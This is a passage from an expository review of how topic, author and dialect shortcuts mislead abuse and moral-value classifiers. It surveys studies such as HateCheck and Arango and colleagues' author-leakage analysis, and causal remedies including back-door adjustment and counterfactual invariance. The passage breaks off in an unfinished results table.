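Wiegand and colleagues tested whether a classifier relied on the football words by training one on Waseem and Hovy's tweets and running it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive. The researchers read the same tweets and judged at most 5% to be abusive, so at least 325 of the roughly 350 flags were false alarms. Disagreement about what counts as abuse is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

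They also deleted 25 topic words from the dataset and repeated the in-domain test, and F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7. Deleting the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3. Both drops were small, but this is weak evidence that the remaining score did not depend on topic. They chose the 25 words from only the 100 with the highest PMI, and a tweet about football commentators contains many other clues to its subject.

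They suggest adding random tweets that contain the suspicious words, since most tweets that mention football are not sexist. They warn that this would not be enough for Waseem and Hovy's dataset, which has many more such words.

### Two accounts behind most of the hateful tweets

A classifier can also succeed on the same dataset by recognising authors. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) recovered 14,949 of the tweets and found that 65% of the hateful ones came from two accounts. One account posted 44% of the sexist tweets, and the other posted 96% of the racist tweets. The classifiers never saw user names, but they could learn an author's style and favourite subjects from the text.

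A detector could recognise only these two accounts, labelling everything from the first "sexist", everything from the second "racist" and all other tweets harmless. If it identified the accounts without error, its F1 would be 0.61 for sexism, 0.98 for racism and 0.92 for the harmless class. The unweighted average is 0.84, and weighting each class by its size gives the 87% that Arango and colleagues report. Published detectors of the time, which used the tweets' text, scored around 80%, apart from two whose developers claimed over 93%.

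Fixing the leaks between training and test data described earlier lowered those two detectors' macro F1 from 93.1 to 73.1 and from 94.5 to 79.6. Arango and colleagues then divided the tweets so that no user appeared in both the training and the test set, and had the detectors classify each tweet only as hateful or not. Macro F1 fell to 43.9 for one detector, which found only 15% of the hateful tweets, and to 34.9 for the other, which found 4%. Judging by the reported precision and recall, about half of the test tweets were hateful, so labeling every tweet "not hateful" would have given a macro F1 of about 32.

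This large drop in performance has more than one cause. Removing an account that posts constantly about Islam from the test set also removes much of the material on that topic, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of author from the effect of topic. The share of hateful tweets also rose from about a third in the whole dataset to about half in the test set, which hurts a detector trained on data with a lower share of hate.

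Arango and colleagues tried to repair the dataset by keeping at most 250 tweets per user in each class and adding hateful tweets from a 2017 dataset by Davidson and others. They trained two detectors on the revised dataset and tested them on 9,000 tweets from SemEval 2019, a shared task on detecting hate against immigrants and women. F1 on the hateful class rose from 21 to 53 for one detector and from 22 to 62 for the other, with half as much training data.

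The improvement is smaller than it looks, because both retrained detectors flagged many more tweets. In the SemEval data, 42% of the tweets are hateful, so flagging every tweet would give an F1 of 59. The first detector caught 64% of hateful tweets, up from 13%, but correctly left only 42% of harmless tweets unflagged, down from 96%. Its average accuracy over the two classes fell from 54.2% to 53.4%, while the second detector's rose from 53.3% to 59.9%.

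### Harmless comments about editing Wikipedia

A topic shortcut can also come from the harmless examples. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, studied about 160,000 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss their work. Crowd workers had labelled about 10% of them "toxic". The researchers sorted the comments into 20 topics using topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They read each topic's most typical words and found that eleven topics concerned running Wikipedia, with words such as "page", "edit", "delete" and "copyright".

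These eleven topics contained 58% of the harmless comments but only 18% of the toxic ones. A baseline that rated comments on any other topic as more likely to be toxic would therefore have an AUC of about 0.70. The cue is useless on other platforms because people there rarely discuss page deletions.

To measure the effect, they trained BERT on the Wikipedia comments and tested it on tweets from the Founta dataset and from Waseem and Hovy's. The table gives the share of each class that the model classified correctly. The last column is for a model trained without the harmless comments on Wikipedia topics.

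| Tweets | All topics | General topics | Wikipedia-like topics | All topics, after the removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive (Founta) | 94% | 94% | 91% | 96% |
| Hateful (Founta) | 62% | 65% | 43% | 67% |
| Sexist (Waseem and Hovy) | 26% | 29% | 17% | 30% |
| Racist (Waseem and Hovy) | 35% | 37% | 20% | 40% |
| Normal (Founta) | 96% | 95% | 99% | 97% |

Macro F1 on the tweets rose from 0.89 to 0.91. It stayed at 0.89 on Wikipedia comments, so an ordinary in-domain test would not have shown any benefit from the removal. Dropping every comment on the eleven topics, including the toxic ones, raised F1 on the tweets from 0.89 to 0.90. This can be done without labels, so a researcher could discard more than half of the collection before paying for annotation.

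Removing harmless examples also changes the balance between the classes, which by itself makes a classifier flag more posts. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko tested this by removing harmless comments at random, and the classifier then caught more abuse but wrongly flagged more normal tweets. Removing the Wikipedia topics improved accuracy on both abusive and normal tweets, so class balance cannot account for the gain.

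Still, the gain is modest, so BERT evidently relied on the shortcut much less than it could have. Training the model on only the eleven Wikipedia topics did more damage. It then wrongly flagged many more normal tweets, apparently because it treated anything unrelated to editing as toxic.

### Identity terms and dialect

The name of a social group can act as a shortcut, much as "football" can. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found that early versions of a toxicity classifier gave high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". In their Wikipedia training data, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. About 10% of all comments were toxic, so about 60% of those containing "gay" were toxic. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*,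 give an example in which toxicity classifiers labelled "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" nontoxic.

People use "gay" as an insult in arguments that have nothing to do with sexuality, so the word can be associated with toxicity even when the topic is not. This cause differs slightly from the one in the football case. Dixon and colleagues tried to correct the problem by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, presumed harmless, that used the overrepresented identity terms to the training data. On artificial sentences built around these terms, AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960, while adding the same number of random passages lowered it to 0.946. On ordinary comments, AUC hardly changed (0.960 before and 0.959 after).

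Dialect is a harder problem because the labels may be wrong. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined the 2017 Davidson dataset, which also supplied the most vulgar part of the MFTC. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words and found a correlation of 0.42 between African American English and the label "offensive". A classifier trained on these tweets wrongly labeled 46% of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English typical of white Americans.

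Sap and colleagues then asked new annotators to judge 1,351 tweets. Annotators who saw only the text said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone, compared with 33.1% among annotators who were also told the dialect. A classifier that reproduced the first group's labels perfectly would repeat their misreadings, and collecting tweets on more varied topics would not correct them.

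Keyword sampling adds to the problem. Davidson and colleagues explain that the 2017 dataset contains a disproportionate amount of African American English because some of its search terms are common in that dialect. They trained classifiers on five datasets and ran them on tweets from users whose language resembled that of mostly black or mostly white neighbourhoods. The classifier trained on the 2017 data labelled 17.3% of tweets from users in the black-neighbourhood group as offensive, compared with 6.5% from users in the white-neighbourhood group.

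Among tweets containing one racial slur, which many African Americans use casually, the rates were much closer, at 41.8% and 34.7%. Among tweets containing a common insult for women, both were about 99%. Much of the overall gap therefore came from how often each group used a few words. But the gap did not always shrink, and in tweets with the insult for women, a classifier trained on the Founta data predicted hate speech 2.7 times as often for the first group. These tweets had no human labels, so the comparison cannot show how many of the flags were mistaken.

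### Tests that keep the group and change the message

"I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants" are about the same group, so a detector that reacts only to the topic must get one of them wrong. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short test sentences, on this principle. They identified likely weaknesses from earlier research and interviews with 21 staff at organisations that deal with online hate, then designed 18 tests of hateful expressions and 11 of harmless sentences that resemble them. They kept a sentence only if at least four of five annotators confirmed its label.

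They tested two BERT models, one trained on the 2017 Davidson dataset and one on the Founta dataset, and two commercial tools, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of cases each one classified correctly on some of the tests.

| Test | Correct answer | BERT (Davidson data) | BERT (Founta data) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred of a group | Hateful | 89 | 91 | 99 | 8 |
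| Neutral mention of a group | Not hateful | 21 | 59 | 84 | 100 |
| Praise of a group | Not hateful | 22 | 53 | 54 | 100 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | Not hateful | 13 | 12 | 4 | 96 |
| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | Not hateful | 27 | 33 | 16 | 80 |
| Harmless swearing | Not hateful | 99 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| All 29 tests | – | 63 | 60 | 77 | 33 |

SiftNinja did well on harmless sentences because it flagged hardly anything. Labeling every sentence hateful would score 69% overall, higher than either BERT model.

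The two copies of BERT had nearly identical macro F1 scores, 70.8 and 70.3, on new tweets from their own datasets, but one correctly classified neutral mentions of a group as harmless about three times as often as the other. Their architecture is the same, so the difference comes from the training data. Davidson and others collected tweets using a list of hate-speech terms, while Founta and others began with a random sample, which probably contains more ordinary mentions of these groups.

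The results on swearing fit the same explanation. Most tweets in the Davidson dataset are offensive but not hateful, and Röttger and colleagues merged these into the harmless class. BERT was therefore trained on thousands of examples in which a swear word did not mean hate, and it learned the distinction almost perfectly.

HateCheck's sentences average nine words and most come from templates, so a detector can pass and still fail on real posts. It also does not include events such as elections or hurricanes, so it tests reliance on group names rather than on topics in general. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends it to ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent.

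The scores above date from December 2020 and January 2021. Newer models can do far better on some similar contrasts, as the low false-alarm rate of a 2026 guard model on XSTest showed. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, also from 2026, most commercial tools still did much better on some topics than on others.

### Different topics or different definitions?

Detectors usually score lower on datasets they were not trained on. Yin and Zubiaga report that BERT lost 2 to 30 points of macro F1 across four datasets, and that some older networks lost more than 30. Topic does not explain all of this loss, because the datasets also differ in what they label.

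Waseem and Hovy's criteria for labelling a tweet racist or sexist include unjustifiably criticising a minority and defending sexism. The Wikipedia annotators looked for rude or disrespectful comments likely to drive someone out of a discussion. A calmly worded stereotype about women clearly meets the first definition but may not meet the second. Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020) note in *Confronting Abusive Language Online* that some of the messages Waseem and Hovy labelled would not count as hate speech in other well-known datasets. They also cite a re-examination of two popular datasets that found 10–15% of the labels questionable.

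Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko's results help separate the two causes by allowing comparisons of different labels within the same topics and of the same label across topics. Among tweets on general topics, their Wikipedia-trained model caught 94% of those labelled abusive in the Founta dataset but only 29% of those labelled sexist by Waseem and Hovy. Broad topic cannot explain this 65-point difference. Much of it probably comes from the different definitions of the labels and the shortage of openly abusive words in the sexist tweets. The model caught every sexist tweet in the profanity topic.

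For a single label, topic has a smaller but still substantial effect. The model detected 65% of hateful tweets on general topics and 43% on topics resembling Wikipedia's. Removing the harmless editing comments from training raised its accuracy on sexist tweets by only 4 points, so most of that gap would remain even with a better mix of topics.

The website that posts come from also matters. The datasets that Wiegand and colleagues compared differed in both source and sampling method, so Razo and Kübler (2020) repeated the comparison within single collections in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*. They drew samples of 20,000 comments from Wikipedia and from the commenting platform Civil Comments, either at random or by searching for contentious words such as "immigration" and "feminism".

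| Collection | F1 on abusive comments, random sample | F1 on abusive comments, topic sample |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 65.6 | 52.0 |
| Civil Comments | 33.7 | 28.9 |

Sampling by topic lowered the score in both collections, but changing the website lowered it more. In Civil Comments, abuse was slightly more common in the topic sample (9.3% against 8.1%), so a shortage of abusive examples cannot explain the lower score there.

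One possible explanation is that topic stops being a useful clue when every comment concerns a contentious subject. But F1 rose to 38.9 when Razo and Kübler narrowed the Civil Comments sample to comments mentioning Trump, which should have made topic even less useful. Abuse was also more common in that sample, at 13.6%, which tends to raise F1 by itself. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the classifier lost a shortcut or the abuse was harder to recognise.

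## What does a causal graph show, and when is topic a legitimate cue?

To decide which cues a classifier should stop using, a researcher needs an account of how the data came about, which scores like Razo and Kübler's don't provide. A causal graph gives this account as a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B if B's other causes stayed the same.

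For a corpus like the MFTC, the graph has roughly these arrows:

| Arrow | How it arises |
|---|---|
| Topic → wording | A hurricane brings its name, place names and hashtags into posts |
| Topic → moral content | A death in police custody prompts appeals to fairness |
| Moral content → wording | People put their judgements into words |
| Wording → label | Annotators read the post and choose a label |
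| Topic → annotators → label | Different people, or different instructions, cover different topics |
| Topic and wording → inclusion | Collectors choose events, then filter posts by moral vocabulary |

The path through the annotators does not go through the text. *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning* (2023) notes that moral datasets differ in annotators and instructions as well as topics.

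In the example of the protest and the storm, the causal graph has no arrow from "march" to the fairness label. The two are correlated only because the event influences both.

### Confounding, selection and the direction of the arrow

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, distinguish two ways a topic and a label can become associated without either causing the other. Under confounding, they share a cause. For instance, people who review books may be more cheerful than people who review clothes, and also quicker to mark reviews as helpful. Under selection, the association comes from the rule for including examples. If a dataset covers only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films attract that many, horror will be associated with high ratings in the dataset even if it isn't elsewhere.

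Selection can create a link between an event and a moral label that doesn't exist in the unfiltered posts. Suppose that people write 1,000 posts about each of two events, and that 20% of the posts about each appeal to fairness. A vocabulary filter keeps all 200 fairness posts about the first event and half of the other 800, so the rate in the sample is 200 of 600, or 33%. If the collector takes a random half of the posts about the second event, its rate stays at 20%. This link disappears when the classifier runs on unfiltered posts, even posts about the same two events. Other links come from how people react to events such as protests and storms, and these last as long as people keep reacting that way. The MFTC probably contains both kinds, since Hoover and colleagues picked events for their moral content and then filtered posts by vocabulary.

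The arrow between text and label can also point either way. When annotators judge a post, the text causes the label. When an author's values shape what they write, the label causes the text. A reviewer's opinion of a film, for example, causes both the star rating and the review. Eisenstein (2022) notes in *Informativeness and Invariance* that researchers can often frame the same problem in either direction. For moral values, the direction depends on what the researcher wants to measure. The MFTC records what readers saw in a tweet, so the text causes its labels. A researcher who uses those labels to study what protesters value is treating them as imperfect measurements of the values that shaped the tweets.

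### Averaging over the events

Landeiro and Culotta (2016), in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, adapted a standard tool of causal inference to text classifiers. Back-door adjustment, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, estimates the effect of *x* on *y* in the presence of a confounder *z*:

P(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ_z P(*y* | *x*, *z*) × P(*z*).

Here do(*x*) means setting *x* to a value instead of observing it. The formula is valid if *x* does not affect *z* and *z* blocks every path between *x* and *y* that contains an arrow pointing into *x*.

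In the running example, *x* is the presence of "march" and *z* is the event. Half of the posts come from each event, so the adjusted chance of a fairness label for a post with "march" is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%. The adjusted chance is the same for a post without "march". In the pooled data, the chances were 58% with the word and 27% without it, because ordinary conditioning weights the events by P(*z* | *x*), and 96% of the posts with "march" come from the protest. Adjustment weights the events by P(*z*), which is 50% for each event whether or not a post contains "march".

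Landeiro and Culotta apply this to thousands of words at once by adding two features to the word list, one for each value of the confounder. During training, the feature for a post's own topic is set to a value *v* and the other to zero. The program doesn't need a new post's topic to classify it. It computes the label's probability once for each topic and averages the results, weighting each by the topic's probability P(*z*).

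Two extra features can matter among thousands because training penalises large weights, so a strongly predictive feature reduces the weights that weaker ones receive. Landeiro and Culotta cite an early self-driving system that relied on a ditch beside the road and did badly where there was no ditch. They use the same tendency deliberately, adding topic features to reduce the weights of words like "march". Setting *v* to 10 instead of 1 strengthens the effect, because a topic feature then needs only a tenth of the weight, and the penalty, which depends on the square of the weight, falls to a hundredth.

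They tested the method by predicting whether 6,000 Twitter users lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder, and varied how strongly gender correlated with city. When that correlation differed most between training and test data, the adjusted classifier (with *v* = 10) was about 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression. When the correlation stayed the same, the adjusted classifier was at most about 2 points less accurate. The adjustment reduced the weights of words such as "bestie" and "makeup" almost to zero, while "brooklyn" and "dodgers" kept most of theirs.

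Adjustment has less data to draw on when topic and label coincide completely. In one of their tests, the task was to identify a Canadian politician's party from speeches, with government or opposition status as the confounder. In the older parliament every Liberal belonged to the governing party, so the data contained no Liberals in opposition. The roles were reversed in the newer parliament. At first, the best method was to discard data until every combination of party and status was equally common. The adjusted classifier did better once 58 examples from the newer parliament were available. Event names cause the same difficulty in moral corpora. If no protest post mentions "Sandy", the data cannot show how annotators would label one that did, and the model has to extrapolate.

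Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, explain when adjustment is worth the trouble. In a linear model with one word, leaving out the confounder biases the word's weight by

bias = β₂ × δ₁,

where β₂ is the strength of the link between confounder and label, and δ₁ the strength of the link between confounder and word. If either is zero, there is nothing to correct. When they classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative, adjusting for the type of business raised F1 by up to 20%, but adjusting for the reviewer's gender slightly lowered it. Gender barely shows in these reviews, and a classifier trained to guess it reached an F1 of only 0.64.

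The method also depends on accurate topic labels. On the Twitter task, adjustment raised F1 from 0.78 to 0.82 with the recorded genders unaltered, but the gain shrank as the experimenters corrupted more of them. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, conclude that standard adjustments are ineffective when the confounder is measured with error, and propose a correction. A researcher who gets topics from clustering software, as Borah and colleagues did, should expect this problem. The problem is less serious when the confounder is a text's source, which is usually recorded. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) applies the same formula to clinical notes from two sources.

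Landeiro and Culotta do not interpret their classifier causally, since it would be strange to think that using a word causes someone to live in New York. A causal interpretation is more natural when annotators choose the labels, because deleting "unjust" from a post may well change the label they choose.

### What invariance requires

Back-door adjustment changes how a classifier weighs words, but does not guarantee that its answer would survive a change of topic. Veitch and colleagues define that stronger property. Let X(*z*) be the text that would have existed if the topic had been *z* and everything else had stayed fixed. A classifier *f* is counterfactually invariant to topic if

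*f*(X(*z*)) = *f*(X(*z*′)) for all topics *z* and *z*′,

apart from cases with probability zero. They divide a text into three parts: whatever the topic does not affect, whatever it affects without any bearing on the label (such as the name "Sandy"), and whatever it affects that does bear on the label (such as a complaint about police violence). An invariant classifier can use only the first part.

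Nobody observes the same post under two topics, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that ordinary data can test. The right condition depends on the graph:

| How the data arose | Condition on an invariant classifier | Meaning for the protest and the storm |
|---|---|---|
| The label shapes the text | *f*(X) is independent of topic, given the label | It flags the same share of fairness posts in both events, and the same share of other posts |
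| The text determines the label, with confounding but no selection | *f*(X) is independent of topic | It flags the same share of all posts in both events |
| The text determines the label, with selection but no confounding, and the link is purely spurious | *f*(X) is independent of topic, given the label | It flags the same share of fairness posts in both events, and the same share of other posts |

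"Purely spurious" means that, given the topic and the part of the text that the topic does not affect, the rest of the text adds no information about the label. Fairness research, which considers race or sex in place of topic, calls independence from that attribute "demographic parity" and independence from it given the label "equalised odds".

The choice affects how accurate a classifier can be. A perfect classifier flags 60% of the protest posts and 10% of the storm posts, so it satisfies independence given the label but violates plain independence. Suppose a developer forces the classifier to flag 35% of each event's 500 posts, or 175 posts per event. The protest has 300 fairness posts, so the classifier misses at least 125. The storm has 50, so at least 125 of its flags there are false alarms. That makes at least 250 errors in 1,000 posts, and no other shared rate does better. Plain independence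 therefore caps accuracy at 75%, the same accuracy as labeling every protest post and no storm posts "fairness".

Veitch and colleagues found similar harm in experiments with BERT, using training penalties that push a classifier towards one condition or the other. In the first experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" in Amazon reviews so that their spelling gave a false clue to the rating. With the condition that matched the graph, reversing the clue changed as few as 1.4% of predictions. With the mismatched condition, it changed at least 2.8%, and achieving good invariance greatly reduced accuracy. In another experiment, BERT predicted whether a product was clothing, and the researchers swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. The mismatched penalty made the classifier more sensitive to the swaps than it was with no penalty.

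These graphs do not fit moral corpora well. Annotators judge the text, so the text determines the label, and the theorem gives no condition for that case when the data combine confounding with selection, as they usually do. A more serious problem is that topic affects the moral content itself. If the protest had been a storm, many of the posts about it would not have mentioned fairness, and a classifier that still gave them the same label would mislabel them. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that an invariant classifier ignores topic-dependent information even when that information is useful in every domain. A classifier of moral values should only have to give the same answer when the event's name and circumstances change but the judgement does not.

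Their guarantee for new domains is also limited. Under certain conditions, the invariant classifier that does best on the training data is also the best invariant classifier in a new domain, but the new domain must have the same causal graph and the same overall label rates. Label rates differ so much within the MFTC that the guarantee would not cover most cases of training on one part of the corpus and applying the classifier to another.

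### Why observed data cannot confirm invariance

Passing the right independence test is necessary for invariance but far from sufficient. Fawkes and Evans (2023) show how large the gap can be in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, using an example small enough to work out by hand.

Suppose a classifier flags 35% of protest posts and 35% of storm posts, and that the two events attract comparable authors. It passes the test of plain independence. Each post has two possible answers, one under each topic, but the data reveal only one of them. Perhaps the classifier would flag the same 35% under either topic, in which case it is perfectly invariant. Or perhaps it would flag one 35% if they were about the protest and a completely different 35% if they were about the storm. Then 70% of its answers would change with the topic. In general, if *p* is the share it leaves unflagged under each topic,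 the share of posts with the same answer under both is

1 − 2*p* + 2λ,

where λ, the share it would leave unflagged under both, can lie anywhere from the larger of 0 and 2*p* − 1 up to *p*. With *p* = 0.65, the answers agree on anything from 30% to 100% of posts, and the observed data would look identical. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions puts a minimum on this agreement.

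They also prove that when all variables are discrete, the only invariant classifiers in almost all causal models are those that use nothing affected by the topic. If the topic affects every feature of the text, such a classifier must give every post the same answer, such as "35%". The result covers only perfect invariance, so it does not exclude a classifier whose answers seldom change. Veitch and colleagues came close to that in their experiment with altered words.

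Editing posts supplies some of the missing pairs, but only for the changes someone thought to make. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something that should not affect the label, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should reverse it. A classifier needs both kinds of test, because one that outputs "35%" for every post passes every invariance test. HateCheck includes sensitivity tests, in the form of paired sentences where one praises a group and the other attacks it.

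### Is every single-word cue spurious?

None of this settles which cues should be removed. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest view in *Competency Problems*, arguing that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Even "amazing" on its own should give no information about whether a review is positive, because negation, sarcasm or metaphor can reverse its meaning and a competent reader considers the whole sentence. They call a task with two labels a competency problem if P(*y* | *x*ᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature *x*ᵢ.

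To explain why real datasets miss this standard, they imagine a person who draws examples from a perfectly balanced source but discards each negative review containing "amazing" with probability *r*. Among the remaining reviews with the word, the share of positive ones is 1/(2 − *r*). A slight bias of *r* = 0.1 gives 52.6%. With 100 such reviews, this is about half a standard error from 50%, which is too small to notice. With 10,000, it is more than five standard errors. More of these "artifacts" therefore become detectable as datasets grow, even if the bias stays the same, so a statistically significant result need not be an important one.

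Models learn such correlations. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a model trained on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to MNLI. The model's probability for each label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words strongly associated with that label in the data than for words with the weakest association.

The standard is too strict for moral value classifiers, though. It would require "unjust" to be as common in posts without a moral judgement about fairness as in posts with one, and people don't write that way. Even in Becker and colleagues' German corpus, which has many neutral passages, moral words can be informative. Gardner and colleagues concede that exploiting "amazing" is useful for classifying reviews accurately. They object to this when the aim is to test whether a machine understands language.

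Eisenstein shows that a word can satisfy their criterion without satisfying invariance, and vice versa. In his toy example, every sentence has a subject, a linking verb and an adjective, as in "The pizza was delicious". Suppose people mostly praise pizza and complain about sushi. "Pizza" then predicts a positive label, although replacing it with "sushi" would never change the sentiment. Suppose also that negated and plain verbs are equally common in positive and negative sentences. Then neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label on its own, but changing either reverses it. A dataset can therefore pass Gardner and colleagues' test even if every word in it affects the label, and fail because of words that nobody would want to remove.

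Eisenstein proposes focusing on words that predict the label even though, under a plausible causal model, changing them would not change the label. In the running example, "March" meets both conditions and "unjust" meets only the first. This seems the better rule, but statistics alone will not identify the shortcuts. As Eisenstein acknowledges, someone has to know enough about the subject to say which changes would affect the label.

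Balancing the data does not avoid that judgement either. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears equally often with each label, but a model can memorise the pairs and then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs as well would leave nothing to learn from these phrases. They add that people rely on default assumptions, such as who is president, when context is missing, and that a model without such defaults would understand less. But they also prefer a model to abstain or ask when the context is insufficient, which weakens their case for defaults.

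Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a more practical distinction, based on two probabilities. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that replacing it would change a text's label. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding it to a text with a different label would produce the first text's label. A director's name in a film review is low on both, so a classifier should ignore it. "Not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a classifier should use it together with other words. When they removed features like "not" from a model's internal representation, the model's performance fell significantly.

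A hurricane's name is usually irrelevant to a tweet's label, while "Black Lives Matter" or "All Lives Matter" may be necessary to interpret the tweet. Neither slogan determines the label by itself. A method that removes everything associated with a topic removes both the hurricane's name and the slogans.

### Seat belts, masks and taxes

Liscio and colleagues go further and argue that moral expression is itself specific to a domain. Their 2022 paper gives two examples. The value of safety concerns seat belts and speed limits in a discussion of driving, but masks and social distancing in a discussion of COVID-19. The word "taxes" may be linked to authority on a libertarian blog but to community on a socialist one.

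A classifier can learn that seat belts and masks both concern safety without identifying the topic, if its training data include both. If the data don't include masks, the classifier lacks the vocabulary, and removing topic information would not help. "Taxes" is harder because the same word points to different values, so the classifier needs context to interpret it. Neither example justifies the cue that worked in the protest and the storm, where the event only indicated how common the label was.

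Back-door adjustment can make predictions worse when a word is evidence for a moral label in one source but not in another. Suppose that on the libertarian blog 50% of posts with "taxes" express authority, against 10% of posts without it, while on the socialist blog the rate is 10% either way. With equal numbers of posts from each blog, adjustment gives 30% for a post with "taxes", which is too low for the libertarian blog and too high for the socialist one. Landeiro and Culotta's version could not represent this difference even during training, because it adds a feature for topic but none for combinations of topic and word.

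Results on the MFTC suggest that much moral language keeps its meaning across events. Liscio and colleagues' classifier, tested on a part of the corpus held out from training, scored far above what topic alone could plausibly achieve. A classifier trained on six parts of the corpus and then on a tenth of the seventh did about as well on the seventh as one trained only on 90% of that part. That would be surprising if each event had its own moral language. Chen and colleagues' good results from prompting also suggest that meaning carries over, though a prompted model may recognise the domain from the text and interpret words accordingly.

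The size of the domain-specific remainder is unknown. When a little local data improves a classifier, the classifier may have learned local meanings, local label rates or the habits of local annotators. A direct test would be to show annotators the same ambiguous sentences with and without their source. Sap and colleagues found that annotators were less likely to consider a tweet offensive when they were told its dialect, which suggests that such information can change the labels.

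### When to keep topic information

Topic is a useful cue, even where it has no moral meaning, if the classifier will keep being used on the same events in the same proportions. In the running example, a classifier that uses the event classifies 75% of posts correctly. One that gives every post the adjusted 35% chance of fairness never predicts fairness and classifies 65% correctly. A forum moderator whose users argue about the same subjects every week has little reason to give up those 10 percentage points, unless the classifier wrongly flags users' harmless posts about a sensitive subject.

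The advantage of relying on topic can reverse on new events. If the next protest has a fairness rate of 10% and the next storm 60%, labelling every protest post "fairness" gives the right answer for about 25% of posts, while the adjusted classifier is still right for about 65%. Real changes are usually milder. In Landeiro and Culotta's 2018 experiments on a political classification task where the link between confounder and label drifted naturally, ordinary logistic regression had an F1 of 0.785 without drift and 0.64 at the largest drift. The adjusted classifier scored about 8 points higher at the largest drift and almost as high without drift. Since adjustment reduced performance so little in these tests, it seems worth using whenever the future mixture of topics is uncertain.

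Using topic as a cue does the most damage when comparing topics, because the classifier can repeat differences from its training data instead of measuring the current ones. Suppose 60% of the protest posts and 10% of the storm posts in the training data appealed to fairness. A classifier that repeats those rates for a new protest and a new storm will report a gap of 50 points, even if the true rate is 30% for both. Forcing the classifier to report equal rates would hide a real gap.

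Comparing two events requires a classifier with equal error rates in both, which means that its predictions are independent of the event given the label. Suppose that in both events a classifier catches 80% of fairness posts and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If fairness posts make up 30% of each event, it flags 31% of the posts in each. If they make up 60% of one event and 10% of the other, it flags 52% and 17%. The gap shrinks from 50 points to 35 but keeps its direction, and a researcher who knows the error rates can correct it.

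The variable to adjust for is therefore usually not the one being compared. Landeiro and Culotta (2016), in *Reducing confounding bias in observational studies that use text classification*, estimated how people's general emotional disposition varies with where they live, treating gender as the confounder. Their adjustment gave more accurate effect sizes over a range of confounding strengths. Adjusting for location would have removed the difference they wanted to measure.

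## Do training methods that remove topic information work?

Landeiro and Culotta's adjustment suits a classifier with one weight per word, but a neural network has no separate weight for "march" that a developer could shrink. Its encoder turns each text into a vector of several hundred numbers that mix topic with moral content, from which the rest of the network predicts the label. Researchers have tried to remove the topic from the vector, change how much each training example counts, or change the examples themselves. The gains on unseen topics are mostly small, and much of the improvement seems to come from correcting for label rates.

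### Training against a topic predictor

Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019), in *Topics to Avoid*, worked on identifying a writer's native language from their English, a task where topic is plainly the wrong cue. Swedes often write about Sweden, so an ordinary classifier learns place names instead of the small errors that Swedish speakers make.

Their method first estimates how strongly the words of a text point to each language. For every word *w* and label *y* they compute a log-odds score, lo(*w*, *y*), which is high if the word is unusually common in texts with that label. They then combine the scores of a text's words:

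p(*y* | *x*) ∝ p(*y*) × Πᵢ p(*w*ᵢ | *y*), with p(*w* | *y*) ∝ σ(lo(*w*, *y*)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This gives each text a set of topic proportions, with one topic per language. A post that mentions Stockholm and Malmö scores high on the Swedish topic. Training then runs as follows:

1. Train the encoder and the classifier to predict the native language.
2. Freeze the encoder, and train a second network, the adversary, to recover the topic proportions from the vector.
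3. Freeze the adversary, and retrain the encoder and classifier to predict the language while pushing the adversary's output towards equal proportions for every topic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a new adversary each time, choosing at random among all the adversaries so far in step 3.

The extra adversaries are necessary because the encoder can keep the topic in a different form. When Kumar and colleagues used only one adversary, it produced equal topic proportions after step 3 but recovered the topics accurately once they retrained it.

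The method was tested on essays by applicants to American universities, with one essay question held out at a time, and on Reddit posts, with unseen topics taken from forums unrelated to Europe. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Texts | Training | Familiar topics | Unseen topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, 11 languages | Standard | 62.0 | 58.3 |
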